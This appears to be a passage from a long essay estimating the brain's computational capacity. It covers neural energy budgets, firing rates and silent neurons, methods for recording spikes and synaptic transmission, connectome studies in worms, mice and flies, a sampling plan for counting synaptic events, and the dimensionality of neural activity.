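Some of the disagreement is about how much energy the brain has available. The familiar figure of 20 watts counts all the energy that the brain's glucose would release if burned. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) calculates that cells capture only 44% of this as ATP, which leaves about 9.6 watts for the whole brain and 4.4 for the cortex. Lennie's ATP figures correspond to about 3.6 watts for the cortex, with less than half a watt going to spikes.

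*Energetics of the brain and AI* describes a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier in which 100 billion neurons fire once per second, 10^15 synapses receive signals at the same rate, and the total power is 20 watts. This works out at 2 × 10^-10 joules per spike, close to Lennie's figure of about 1.5 × 10^-10. Meier's firing rate is six times higher than Lennie's, mainly because his calculation assigns all 20 watts to spikes and synapses and leaves out the energy used to maintain resting voltages and the energy lost in making ATP.

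The energy needed for a spike also helps check claims about the brain's speed. National Geographic's *You're a Dim Bulb* quotes a press release in which the engineer Kwabena Boahen says the brain performs 10^16 synaptic events per second on ten watts. By Lennie's estimate of the energy per event, ten watts would support only about 10^15 per second, even if the brain used energy for nothing else.

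Attwell and Laughlin worked in the opposite direction to Lennie. They started by assuming that neurons in the rat cortex fire four times per second, then added up the energy each process uses and checked the total against measured energy use. Howarth and colleagues kept this assumed rate when they revised the energy budget. The percentages below are shares of the energy used for signalling, which excludes general upkeep such as replacing proteins.

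| Process | 2001 budget | 2012 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sending spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Currents in the receiving neuron | 34% | 50% |
| Maintaining resting voltage | 13% | 20% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter | 6% | 9% |

The revision lowered the predicted energy use for signalling from 30 to 20.4 micromoles of ATP per gram of tissue per minute. Upkeep brings the total to between 27 and 41, which overlaps the 33 to 50 measured in rats, so a rat's brain can supply enough energy for its neurons to fire four times per second. The human cortex probably can't, because it makes only about 12 micromoles per gram per minute for all purposes and its synapses are about as densely packed as a rat's.

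Another budget divides the energy by purpose rather than by process. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) assigned 0.2 watts to computation and more than twenty times as much to long-distance communication. In a later version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, they put computation at 0.1 watts and communication at 3.5 watts. In *Brain power*, a commentary on their work, Balasubramanian (2021) explains that communication moves information from one place to another unchanged, as the optic nerve does. Computation turns inputs into a different output, as when a neuron combines its incoming signals and encodes the result in the intervals between its spikes.

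Levy and Calvert count spikes and transmitter release as communication, so no row of the table corresponds to their 0.1 watts. They also seem to cover more tissue than Attwell and Laughlin, who dealt only with grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026) assigns 3.09 watts to the cortex's grey matter and 1.85 to its white matter, the bundles of long axons that link distant areas. Since Levy and Calvert's 3.5 watts exceeds the grey-matter figure, it presumably includes some of those axons.

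The energy budget suggests that moving signals around limits the brain's activity much more than processing them does. It doesn't show that the cortex computes very little, because energy use is a poor measure of how much a process accomplishes, and a neuron can't combine signals from other neurons unless something carries them there.

This reasoning works poorly for the cerebellum, where the numerous granule cells use 71% of their signalling energy to maintain their resting voltage. Howarth and colleagues assumed that granule cells fire three times per second, because they found no good measurement. Doubling that rate would raise the signalling energy of the cerebellar cortex by only 17%, so it is hard to infer from energy use how often these cells fire.

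### Recorded rates and neurons that rarely fire

Recordings usually give higher firing rates than Lennie's estimate. Howarth and colleagues cite averages of 3.8 spikes per second in sleeping rodents and 7.8 in rodents running through a textured environment, both from the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. Lennie mentions an average of three per second in 230 neurons from the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised monkeys looking at uniform light. In recent recordings from patients during brain surgery, the single neurons that researchers could distinguish generally fired a few times per second or less.

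Part of the gap may be a real difference between species. By Lennie's estimate, a spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in a human neuron as in a rat neuron, yet a gram of human cortex uses only a third as much glucose as a gram of rat cortex, which implies that human neurons fire less. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varies by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. If human neurons need more energy per spike, they must fire less often to keep their total energy use similar. But she also challenged the usual assumption that individual neurons use more energy in larger brains. If human spikes use less energy than Lennie estimated, the difference in firing rates could be smaller.

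The rest of the gap probably comes from how researchers find neurons. An electrode placed beside a neuron detects it only when it fires, and the experimenter needs a fair number of spikes to tell one cell from its neighbours. If a recording lasts ten minutes and the analysis requires 100 spikes per cell, the data will miss any neuron that fires less than 0.17 times per second, including one firing at Lennie's average rate. Lennie likewise expected recordings from the visual cortex to over-represent spontaneously active cells.

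Other neuroscientists have called the missing cells "dark neurons", after dark matter. They point out that methods that don't rely on spikes to find cells have detected many neurons that fire rarely, or only in response to very specific stimuli. Low activity can't account for every missing neuron, though, because an electrode can reliably distinguish only the few cells closest to it and so also misses some active neurons slightly further away.

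The bias matters because firing rates are very uneven. In the cortex they roughly follow a log-normal distribution, meaning the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve, so most neurons fire slowly and a small minority fire fast. If the natural logarithm of the rate has a standard deviation of 1.5, an illustrative value, the median neuron fires at about a third of the average rate, and the most active tenth of neurons produce nearly 60% of all spikes. An experimenter who mostly finds cells in that top tenth will greatly overestimate the average.

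*The dark matter of the brain* (2019), a review by Saak Ovsepian, argues that the great majority of neurons in an intact brain are "permanently silent", meaning that they never fire. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Silent Neurons*, was not convinced. Many studies do find that only a minority of the neurons in a region fire, even during stimulation that activates the region, but they observe each neuron for a limited time. If a neuron fires at random at rate r, its chance of staying silent for a time T is e^(−rT). A neuron that fires on average once every ten minutes, or 144 times a day, has about a 5% chance of staying silent for half an hour. Half an hour of silence therefore doesn't show that a neuron never fires.

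### How the fraction in use depends on the time window

The same formula shows why "the fraction of the brain in use" is meaningful only over a stated period of time. If a neuron's spikes are independent of one another, the chance that it fires at least once in a window of length T is 1 − e^(−rT). The results for four firing rates follow.

| Average spikes per second | 100 milliseconds | 1 second | 1 minute |
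|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 1% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 9.5% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 4 | 33% | 98% | nearly 100% |

At 0.1 spikes per second, 1% of neurons would fire in a given tenth of a second, but almost all neurons would fire at some point in the next minute. Lennie's strong signals could also spread across the cortex over time. If one neuron in 312 fired strongly for 200 milliseconds, and a new set that had not yet fired strongly followed each time, every neuron in the cortex would have done so after 62 seconds.

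Real neurons fire less evenly than this. Many fire in bursts, and a neuron that averages 0.1 spikes per second in bursts of ten starts a burst only once every 100 seconds on average, so it has a 45% chance of being active in a given minute. Differences in firing rate between neurons also reduce the share active in a given minute. If nine neurons in ten fire 0.01 times per second and the tenth fires 0.91 times, the average is still 0.1, but only about half of the neurons fire in a given minute, though nearly all of them fire within an hour.

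Low activity at any instant is therefore no evidence that most of the brain is idle. A person may use a large part of the cortex over a few minutes or hours, even though only a small percentage of it is active at once. An estimate of operations per second depends on the average number of synaptic events, which is the same whether a few neurons do all the firing or the firing is spread across all of them over time. An estimate of memory depends heavily on how many different neurons fire, because a computer that imitated the brain would have to store the connections of every neuron that might fire later.

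The popular belief that people use only ten per cent of their brains confuses these two things. National Geographic counters it by noting that the cortex has only enough energy to power 1% of its neurons at any time. That is a fair summary of Lennie, but it could easily start a new myth if readers assumed that the same 1% is active all day. Energy measurements also contradict the idea that the brain is largely idle until it has a task. *The restless brain* reports that a demanding task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5% above its resting level. The brain is already busy at rest, and a task mostly changes which neurons are active.

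### Whether a silent neuron conveys information

A neuron can convey information by staying silent if it could have fired. In information theory, an event with probability p conveys log2(1/p) bits, so unlikely events convey more. If a neuron has a 1% chance of firing in any 100-millisecond interval, a spike conveys 6.6 bits and a silent interval only 0.014, but there are on average 99 silent intervals for every one with a spike. The neuron therefore conveys an average of 0.081 bits per interval, about 18% of it through silence. If Ovsepian's permanently silent neurons exist, their silence conveys no information because it is certain.

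Silence can also directly affect other cells. Purkinje cells in the cerebellum fire around 50 times per second and inhibit the neurons they connect to. When a Purkinje cell pauses, those neurons can fire more easily. The pause acts as a signal, but event-based counting treats it as no computation. In the cortex, where most neurons are excitatory and already quiet, one more silent interval usually changes very little.

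The same arithmetic helps explain why neurons fire so seldom. A neuron would convey the most information, an average of one bit per interval, if it fired in half of all intervals. But that is only two bits per spike, while a neuron that fires in 1% of intervals conveys about eight bits per spike. *Energetic substrate availability regulates synchronous activity in an excitatory neural network* notes that real neurons very rarely fire at half their maximum rate, and suggests that cortical networks instead maximize the information they convey per unit of energy. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes experimental support from synapses between the retina and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Larger currents at these synapses would transmit more information, but currents of the natural size transmit the most per unit of energy. The energy-efficiency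 theory also accounts for the low release probabilities of cortical synapses.

If an active neuron uses R times as much energy as a silent one, the fraction p of active neurons that gives the most information per unit of energy satisfies p = (1 − p)^R. By Lennie's figures, a neuron that fires ten spikes in 200 milliseconds uses more than 100 times as much energy as one at rest, which puts the best fraction at about 3%. Lennie cites the same figure from earlier work by William Levy and Robert Baxter.

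But 3% is about ten times the share of neurons that Lennie thinks the whole cortex has the energy to keep strongly active at once. If 3% of neurons were strongly active wherever the cortex was working, less than a tenth of the cortex could work at any one time. He suggests this is one reason the brain needs attention, which would direct limited energy to the areas a task requires. If he is right, the effective capacity of the whole cortex is well below the sum of what its areas can do separately, because they cannot all be strongly active together.

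## Measuring which connections are used

An energy budget gives an average firing rate for the whole cortex, but it can't show which neurons fired or which of their synapses transmitted a signal. Researchers have to record from or stimulate the cells to find that out. In this section, effective capacity means the connections that carry a signal and change what the receiving neuron does.

An ideal experiment would record every spike, every release of transmitter that followed, and the effect of each release on the receiving neuron, in an animal behaving normally. Following transmission at a synapse takes about 100 measurements per second, so the 180 to 320 trillion synapses in a human brain would produce 2 to 3 × 10^16 measurements every second. Nobody has come close to such an experiment in any species. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet captured single spikes from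 more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm, and large recordings from freely moving animals are rare.

### Recording spikes

A dense electrode probe is a thin needle with hundreds of electrical contacts along its length. When a nearby neuron fires, the contacts pick up a small voltage change, and software assigns each pulse to a cell by its shape and position. The timing is accurate to about a millisecond, but a probe detects only neurons close to its track. The largest recordings reach a few thousand neurons, while one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds about 120,000. In people, researchers can use probes only during medical treatment and in a tiny volume of tissue. Probes also tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, and they don't show what happens at individual synapses.

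Calcium imaging records far more cells. When a neuron fires, more than 100,000 calcium ions enter its cell body. Researchers give the animal a gene for a protein that glows when it binds calcium, then film the glow through a microscope. They have recorded about a million neurons in mouse cortex this way, and about 80% of the small, transparent brain of a larval zebrafish. But the glow outlasts the spike, and the microscope typically takes only 1 to 30 images per second, so spikes close together blur into one signal.

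In *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 neurons in a six-day-old zebrafish for two hours. Each image of the whole brain took 0.9 seconds, so firing five times in that interval would differ from firing once only in how brightly the neuron glowed. One advantage over probes for estimating average activity is that a neuron did not have to fire often to be included, because the team trained software on about 2,000 hand-marked neurons to recognise cell bodies in the images.

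Voltage imaging uses proteins whose brightness changes with the voltage across a neuron's membrane. It is fast enough to resolve single spikes, and in principle it can also show voltage changes too small to trigger one. Researchers have recently filmed tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish at close to the necessary speed, though only for short periods.

### Recording transmission at single synapses

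Recording spikes shows when a neuron fires, but its synapses may not release any transmitter in response. Researchers detect the release itself with fluorescent glutamate indicators, like the one Holderith and Nusser used in the hippocampus.

The signal is hard to see because a spike typically releases at most one vesicle, and the few thousand glutamate molecules it contains disappear from the gap within a millisecond (Aggarwal, Negrean and colleagues, 2025, *Glutamate indicators with increased sensitivity and tailored deactivation rates*). With the previous generation of indicators, researchers could rarely follow more than a few dozen synapses at once in a living animal, while a single cortical neuron receives thousands.

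Aggarwal and colleagues screened more than 3,000 variants of the protein and chose two. One fades in about 26 milliseconds, so it can follow signals in quick succession. The other takes about 153 milliseconds, which blurs rapid signals but lets the microscope take fewer images per second and cover more synapses. Both can detect a single vesicle. When the team showed mice a flickering pattern and filmed the dendrites of neurons in layer 5, the slower protein revealed responses at 19% of the sites on a typical dendrite, compared with 2% for the older protein. Relying on the older protein would therefore have led researchers to underestimate the share of synapses that respond to a stimulus by a factor of nine, and 19% may still be too low.

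These proteins do not detect transmission at most inhibitory synapses, which use other transmitters. They also detect glutamate whether or not the receiving neuron responds to it, so a silent synapse without AMPA receptors can light up like any other. Cortical tissue has about one glutamate synapse per cubic micrometre, so light from one can spill into the next. The proteins may also alter the signals they measure. *Optical measurement of glutamate release robustly reports short-term plasticity* describes slight changes in the currents produced by single vesicles in cells with a protein of this family. The protein also missed most single-vesicle releases at the synapse studied.

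### Imaging the whole human brain

Several methods can measure activity across a whole living human brain. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the combined electrical activity of large groups of neurons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. Positron emission tomography (PET) can track a radioactive form of glucose to estimate how much glucose each region uses, averaged over many minutes.

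All three are much too coarse to show which connections are in use. By Lennie's figures, human cortex has about 40,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so a cube two millimetres across, a typical size for one point in an fMRI scan, holds more than 300,000 neurons and over two billion synapses. If the signal from that cube rises, a few neurons may be firing fast or many may be firing slightly more. The methods are useful for comparing regions, though, and PET gives an absolute rate of energy use that can be used to check other estimates.

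### Why recording is not enough

If neuron A has a synapse on neuron B, and B usually fires just after A, the synapse may be the cause. But a third neuron may instead be driving both, with a slightly longer delay to B, in which case removing the synapse would not change the firing pattern. Recording more neurons helps only if that third neuron is among them. A recording also provides little evidence about connections between neurons that were quiet at the time.

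Researchers can test whether neuron A influences neuron B by making A fire and recording B's response. In optogenetics, they give neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein and trigger spikes with a flash of light. Two-photon lasers can aim the light at single cells. If B responds reliably when A is made to fire, A influences B, though the signal may have travelled through other neurons. To test for a direct connection, the experimenter can place an electrode in B and look for a current that begins within a few milliseconds of the flash.

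This work is slow because most pairs of neurons have no synapse between them. As the review *Multiphoton Neurophotonics* points out, most flashes therefore produce no response in the receiving cell. In *Rapid learning of neural circuitry from holographic ensemble stimulation*, Triplett, Gajowa and colleagues (2025) sped it up by stimulating random groups of neurons together. If a group produces a current in the receiving cell, at least one member probably connects to that cell. Each neuron appears in many groups, so an algorithm can work out which neurons produced the current. A second program, a neural network, separates overlapping currents so that the next flash can come before the previous current dies away.

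Stimulating each of 1,000 candidate neurons 15 times takes 25 minutes if an experimenter targets them one at a time at the usual ten flashes per second, but 30 seconds in groups of ten at 50 flashes per second. Triplett and colleagues found a similar speedup in simulations, but they estimate that the method makes real experiments about ten times faster. They tested about 12,000 candidate neurons in slices of cortex. Much of that work was on a class of inhibitory neurons whose strong connections are relatively easy to detect, so the method may do less well on the many weak synapses between excitatory cells. It also maps inputs to only one receiving cell at a time.

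Experiments in living animals can study more of the brain at once, but they identify a signal's route somewhat less precisely. *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope* (Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues, 2026) describes a microscope that stimulates chosen neurons in one or several areas of mouse cortex while recording the effects in others. According to the review *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces*, scattered light can activate the wrong cells and repeated exposure damages tissue, which limits how many neurons an experiment can target.

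Stimulation shows what a connection can do, which may differ from what it normally does. If A almost never fires in ordinary life, a strong response to a forced spike is weak evidence that the animal relies on the connection. Silencing A during natural behaviour would be a better test, but other neurons may compensate, so if silencing A had no effect, the result would be hard to interpret.

### Wiring and influence in a worm

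The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has about 300 neurons. Anatomists have mapped its wiring more thoroughly than any other animal's, so it is a good animal for testing whether a connectome, or wiring diagram, predicts which neurons influence which. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time, every 30 seconds, and filmed calcium activity in the others. Their recordings from 113 worms covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head, with A to B and B to A counted separately.

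Only 1,310 pairs, about 6%, passed the researchers' test for a functional connection, meaning that the second neuron responded reliably when they stimulated the first. About 11% of these connections were inhibitory. The 6% is a lower limit because the test was strict, and many pairs passed neither this test nor a separate one for reliably having no response. The 6% is a share of neuron pairs, many of which have no synapse between them, so it doesn't mean that the worm uses only 6% of its synapses.

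Pairs with a direct connection in the wiring diagram were more likely to show an influence than pairs without one. But a large fraction of the directly connected pairs passed the test for no response, and some pairs with no direct connection responded strongly.

A signal can reach a neuron by many routes, so Randi and colleagues also simulated the whole network. They took the strength of each connection from synapse counts and inferred from gene expression whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. The simulation predicted response sizes less accurately than assigning every pair of neurons the average response. The fit improved when the researchers adjusted the strengths and signs to match the data without adding connections, but it remained poor.

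The researchers suggest this happens because the worm's neurons also signal outside synapses. Many neurons release neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. A wiring diagram doesn't show these routes. The researchers tested the idea in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed for this kind of release. The mutants had a smaller share of functional connections, and their responses matched the anatomy somewhat better. In 53 pairs of neurons, the connection was present in normal worms and reliably absent in mutants.

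The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which has few outgoing synapses. Stimulating it still produced strong responses in three types of neuron with no direct connection to it. The shortest synaptic routes to them depend on single contacts that appear in only one of four mapped worms. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes, and their responses were weak or absent in the mutants.

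Randi and colleagues held the worms still during the experiment, and the added genes had already slowed this strain to about a fifth of normal speed or less. Calcium imaging can also miss small voltage changes, and it reveals inhibition only in neurons that were already active. Some of the wired pairs that seemed not to interact may therefore do so in a healthy, moving worm.

The wiring diagram may also be a better guide than the simulation suggested. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model that learned its connection strengths from recordings of this kind but could use only connections found in the anatomy. When tested on worms left out of the fitting, its accuracy was 92% of the level set by how reproducible their responses were. Models with shuffled wiring did much worse, and adding connections not found in the anatomy did not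 help.

Both results suggest that synapse counts are a poor guide to strength, since the successful model had to learn its strengths from activity. They differ on how much signalling happens outside synapses. The mutants are more direct evidence on that point, because a fitted model could represent a neuropeptide response as a signal that crossed several synapses. The implications for people are less clear. Mammals also have neuropeptides, but diffusion suits a tiny animal and may be too slow or too weak to have the same effect in a larger brain.

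### Activity and wiring in the same mouse

The MICrONS project (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) is the largest attempt to combine activity with wiring in mammals. For *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025), Bae, Baptiste and colleagues showed videos to one mouse while recording calcium activity in an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons. They then cut the same tissue, roughly a cubic millimetre, into nearly 28,000 slices and spent about six months imaging them with electron microscopes.

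Software detected 524 million synapses. In a test against 8,611 hand-marked synapses, it found 89% of the real ones, and 96% of its detections were correct. The true total is therefore probably about 8% higher, a small error for this subject.

Far fewer neurons have both a reliable wiring diagram and a recording. Experts matched 15,439 neurons in the electron microscope images to cells in the calcium films, but the team made these films in 14 separate scans over about a week, so it never recorded all the neurons together. Proofreaders have corrected the axons of 1,433 neurons to varying degrees. An axon needs 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. Even a well-traced axon can lead to neurons whose activity wasn't recorded. One neuron that Bae and colleagues use as an example has 1,412 outgoing synapses in the volume, of which 365 lead to neurons with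 recorded activity.

In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used 148 of the traced neurons and 4,811 of their partners to test whether neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect. Neighbouring neurons often respond alike and also have more chances to connect, so the team compared each neuron's partners with cells whose dendrites came within five micrometres of its axon without forming a synapse. The partners' responses were more similar to the neuron's than those of the other cells were. Pairs with more similar responses also had more and larger synapses. Within the primary visual cortex, there was only about one synapse for every millimetre of dendrite within reach of an axon, so being close was far from enough for two neurons to connect.

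Ding and colleagues also trained artificial neural networks on a simple task and found the same pattern of connections. Removing connections between similar units damaged performance more than removing random ones. If the same is true of a mouse, a connection's value depends partly on which neurons it links, and a plain count would not capture this. But nobody stimulated the neurons in the MICrONS mouse, so the data cannot show whether firing together leads similar neurons to connect or results from their connections. The data also cannot show how often any of the 524 million synapses transmitted.

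### Predicting activity from a wiring diagram

If researchers could predict activity from wiring alone, they would not need to record from every synapse. Most progress toward this has been in fruit flies. Zanichelli and colleagues report that simulations of the entire adult fly brain have correctly predicted neural responses and the roles of circuits in feeding and grooming.

These simulations require several assumptions beyond the anatomy. According to the review *Connectomes*, modellers infer whether a connection excites or inhibits from the transmitter they think it uses, and estimate its strength by multiplying the number of synapses by a constant. The model neurons are simple and leave out most of what happens in dendrites. The review concludes that such models are useful for predicting how groups of neurons behave, rather than single cells.

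*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes a model of the fly's visual system that predicted responses across dozens of experiments with only a few adjustable values. But it also cites theoretical work which found that the same wiring can usually produce many different patterns of activity. Recordings from a small subset of neurons can show which pattern is right. This suggests that, for large brains, a good wiring map and a modest number of recordings might provide much of the information that a complete recording would.

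Newer fly models extend the approach. *Visual Function Profiles via Multi-Path Aggregation Reveal Neuron-Level Responses* (2025) predicts how neurons throughout the fly brain respond to visual input by combining the paths that lead to each one. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports behaviour from an untrained model based on the wiring of a fly's brain and nerve cord. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) is more relevant to counting connections because it found that, in a model of a fly larva, the number and strength of connections determined the overall response, while the exact wiring determined how inputs were routed. If larger brains work the same way, estimating total activity may not require an exact wiring diagram, but estimating useful work would.

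In zebrafish, the main effort so far has been to predict activity from earlier activity. Lueckmann and colleagues set a test in which a model is given either a few seconds or a few minutes of a recording and must forecast the next half-minute for every neuron. Their models generally beat simple guesses, such as repeating each neuron's recent average, but still left room for improvement. None of them used the fish's wiring map, which proofreaders were still correcting in March 2025. Once the map is complete, researchers can test how much knowing the wiring improves the forecasts in a vertebrate whose whole brain has been filmed.

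This cannot be done for a person any time soon. The largest human brain sample mapped at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

### A sampling plan for the human cortex

A study of one person's cortex could still estimate the number of synaptic events per second. It would not have to record from any synapse, because an event is only the arrival of a spike. The total is

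events per second = S × r × (1 + c)

where S is the number of synapses and r is the average firing rate per neuron. The term c corrects for any tendency of busy neurons to have more or fewer outgoing synapses than quiet ones. It equals the correlation between firing rate and synapse number, times the standard deviation of each divided by its average.

The researchers would estimate S by measuring the volume of the cortex with an MRI scan and multiplying it by the density of synapses in small blocks of tissue. The volume is about 470,000 cubic millimetres on Lennie's figures, so the usual estimates of 140 to 165 trillion synapses imply a density of 300 to 350 million per cubic millimetre. Software errors would matter little if they were as small as in MICrONS. The main risk is that the blocks are unrepresentative, because living tissue comes from wherever a surgeon had to operate and the rest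 of this person's cortex would be available only after death. The high value in the table below is Lennie's assumption.

Researchers would measure firing rates with probes at as many sites as the patient's treatment allows. Chance error is manageable. If rates follow a log-normal distribution with the spread of 1.5 used earlier as an illustration, about 850 independently chosen neurons would give an average with a standard error of 10%. Missing the quiet neurons is a much more serious problem, and a larger sample wouldn't fix it. Suppose the probes detect 100 neurons that average two spikes per second, while anatomy shows that 300 were within range. The true average is 0.67 spikes per second if the other 200 never fire, 0.8 if they fire at 0.2 spikes per second, and 2 if they fire as often as the recorded ones. Researchers could measure this bias in mice by using a probe and an imaging method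 on the same tissue, but the correction might not apply to people.

The next problem is to extend those rates to parts of the cortex without a probe, and to a normal day instead of hours in a hospital bed. PET scans could show which areas use more energy than the sampled ones, and scans at different times could show how much this changes. However, Lennie estimated that only about an eighth of the cortex's energy goes to spikes. A 5% rise in energy use could therefore mean anything from no extra spikes to 40% more, depending on how much of it went to spikes rather than upkeep. This uncertainty would probably be the largest source of error in the extrapolation, so the table includes a factor between 0.7 and 1.4 to account for it.

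The correction c is the hardest part to measure, because it requires recording the firing rate and tracing the full axon of the same neurons. Axons leave any block of tissue small enough to image, so the number of synapses outside it is unknown. If the spread of firing rates is the same and the standard deviation in synapse number is half the average, a correlation of 0.2 or −0.2 between firing rate and synapse number would make c about 0.3 or −0.3. These are guesses, but they show that even a weak correlation matters when firing rates are so uneven.

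| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the cortex | 1.4 × 10^14 | 1.55 × 10^14 | 3.3 × 10^14 |
| Average spikes per second at sampled sites | 0.67 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Factor for other areas and times | 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Factor for synapses per neuron (1 + c) | 0.7 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Synaptic events per second | 5 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^15 |

The middle result is about twice the energy-budget estimate, which uses the same number of synapses and the corrected rate of nearly 0.4 spikes per second. The two agree reasonably well, though the recording figures here are hypothetical.

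The high result is 26 times the low one, but this assumes that every error goes in the same direction. If the errors are independent, combining them on a logarithmic scale gives a range of about fivefold. A perfect synapse count would narrow this only to about fourfold. Knowing the true average firing rate at the sampled sites would narrow it to about 3.5-fold, so finding the quiet neurons would help more than counting synapses more accurately.

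## Redundancy: many neurons carrying the same information

A count of synaptic events includes every spike as a separate contribution, even when a hundred neurons are signalling the same thing. Effective capacity here means dimensionality, the number of independent patterns in the neurons' joint activity. If neurons duplicate one another, dimensionality is lower than the number of active cells, and a computer might reproduce what the group does with far fewer numbers.

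### Averaging out noise

One reason for duplication is that single neurons are unreliable. Suppose a neuron signals the brightness of a light through its firing rate, and a certain brightness makes it fire five times per second on average. If the spikes come at random, the count in any one second has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2, so an estimate of brightness from this neuron alone would typically be off by about 45%. A hundred such neurons together produce 500 spikes per second on average, with a standard deviation of about 22, which cuts the error to 4.5%. Averaging over N neurons divides the noise by √N if their noise is independent.

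Shared noise limits the benefit. If the noise in any two neurons has a correlation of ρ and a variance of σ², the variance of their average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

which can't fall below ρσ² however many neurons take part. With a correlation of only 0.01, the first hundred neurons bring the variance to within a factor of two of that limit, and thousands more would achieve little.

The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that one neuron is probably too unreliable to represent a variable by itself, which would explain why the brain uses so many neurons for each variable. Digital hardware has almost no such noise, so one stored number might replace the whole group. Carlsmith thought matching the brain could therefore take much less computation than his main estimate, and he put the question at the top of his list for further work.

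### The participation ratio

To measure dimensionality, researchers count each neuron's spikes in successive short intervals and calculate how the counts vary together. The result is a covariance matrix, a table with a row and a column for every neuron. Entries on the diagonal give the variance of each neuron's activity, and the other entries give the covariance of each pair. Principal component analysis then finds a set of uncorrelated patterns across the neurons that together account for all of this variance. The variance of each pattern is an eigenvalue of the matrix, written λ, and the participation ratio is

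D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_N²)

If k patterns have equal variance and the rest have none, D equals k. Patterns with much less variance than the others add little to D.

If 100 neurons are independent and each one's activity has a variance of 1, all 100 eigenvalues are 1, so D = 100² ÷ 100 = 100. If the neurons instead all follow one shared signal exactly, one eigenvalue is 100 and the rest are zero, so D = 100² ÷ 100² = 1. If half of each neuron's variance comes from the shared signal and half from its own independent noise, one eigenvalue is 50.5 and the other 99 are 0.5. The eigenvalues still add up to 100, but their squares add up to 2,575, so D is about 3.9.

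When the shared signal supplies a fraction ρ of every neuron's variance, the formula simplifies to D = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ²], which gives these values:

| Variance from the shared signal | 100 neurons | 1,000 neurons | 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 909 | 5,000 |
| 10% | 50 | 91 | 99 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even a weak correlation greatly reduces dimensionality when there are enough neurons. At a correlation of 1%, 100 neurons look almost completely independent, but 10,000 neurons have a dimensionality of only 5,000. At 10%, the dimensionality can never exceed 100, however many neurons are recorded. The measure also counts noise, which is a weakness. Every row of the table except the first contains exactly one signal, so where D is 50 or 5,000, nearly all of it is noise.

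### Ten dimensions or hundreds

Since the early 2000s, many recordings of dozens to hundreds of neurons have shown that a few patterns account for most of the activity. Neuroscientists call the limited region that such activity occupies a neural manifold. Carlsmith took a figure of about ten dimensions for local networks of thousands of neurons from a 2017 version of Wärnberg and Kumar's *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* (2019). Wärnberg and Kumar relied on earlier recordings rather than measuring this themselves, and used simulated networks to study what low dimensionality implies for learning.

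Wärnberg and Kumar wanted to explain an experiment in which monkeys controlled a computer interface with their brain activity. The monkeys learned quickly when the task required patterns within the existing manifold, and slowly or not at all when it required patterns outside it. In simulations, rearranging patterns inside the manifold left the synaptic weights almost unchanged, but producing patterns outside it required a complete rewiring. If real circuits behave the same way, low dimensionality limits what a circuit can do in the short term, though learning may eventually change that limit.

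Newer recordings suggest that ten is too low. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, analysed electrode recordings from the visual cortex of mice that were free to run on a treadmill in front of a grey screen. Each of the 26 sessions covered between 125 and 520 neurons. To estimate the dimensionality of larger groups, they wrote the participation ratio as

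D = N ÷ [1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²)]

where m is the average covariance between neurons, s is the standard deviation of the covariances, and v is the standard deviation of the neurons' variances, all divided by the average variance. In the table above, m equals ρ while s and v are zero. In the mice, s was much larger than m during any one state of activity. Some pairs of neurons tended to rise together while others moved in opposite directions, which nearly cancelled out in the average but still restricted the patterns the group could produce.

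The participation ratio levelled off by the time the group reached a few thousand neurons. It is therefore small relative to the size of the network, but Dahmen and colleagues stress that it is still at least in the hundreds. They checked their method on images of up to 10,000 neurons in another part of the mouse cortex, where extrapolating from 275 neurons agreed well with direct measurement. The extrapolation assumes that correlations in a larger group resemble those in the sample. This is reasonable within a small area, but riskier across the whole cortex, where distant neurons may be less correlated.

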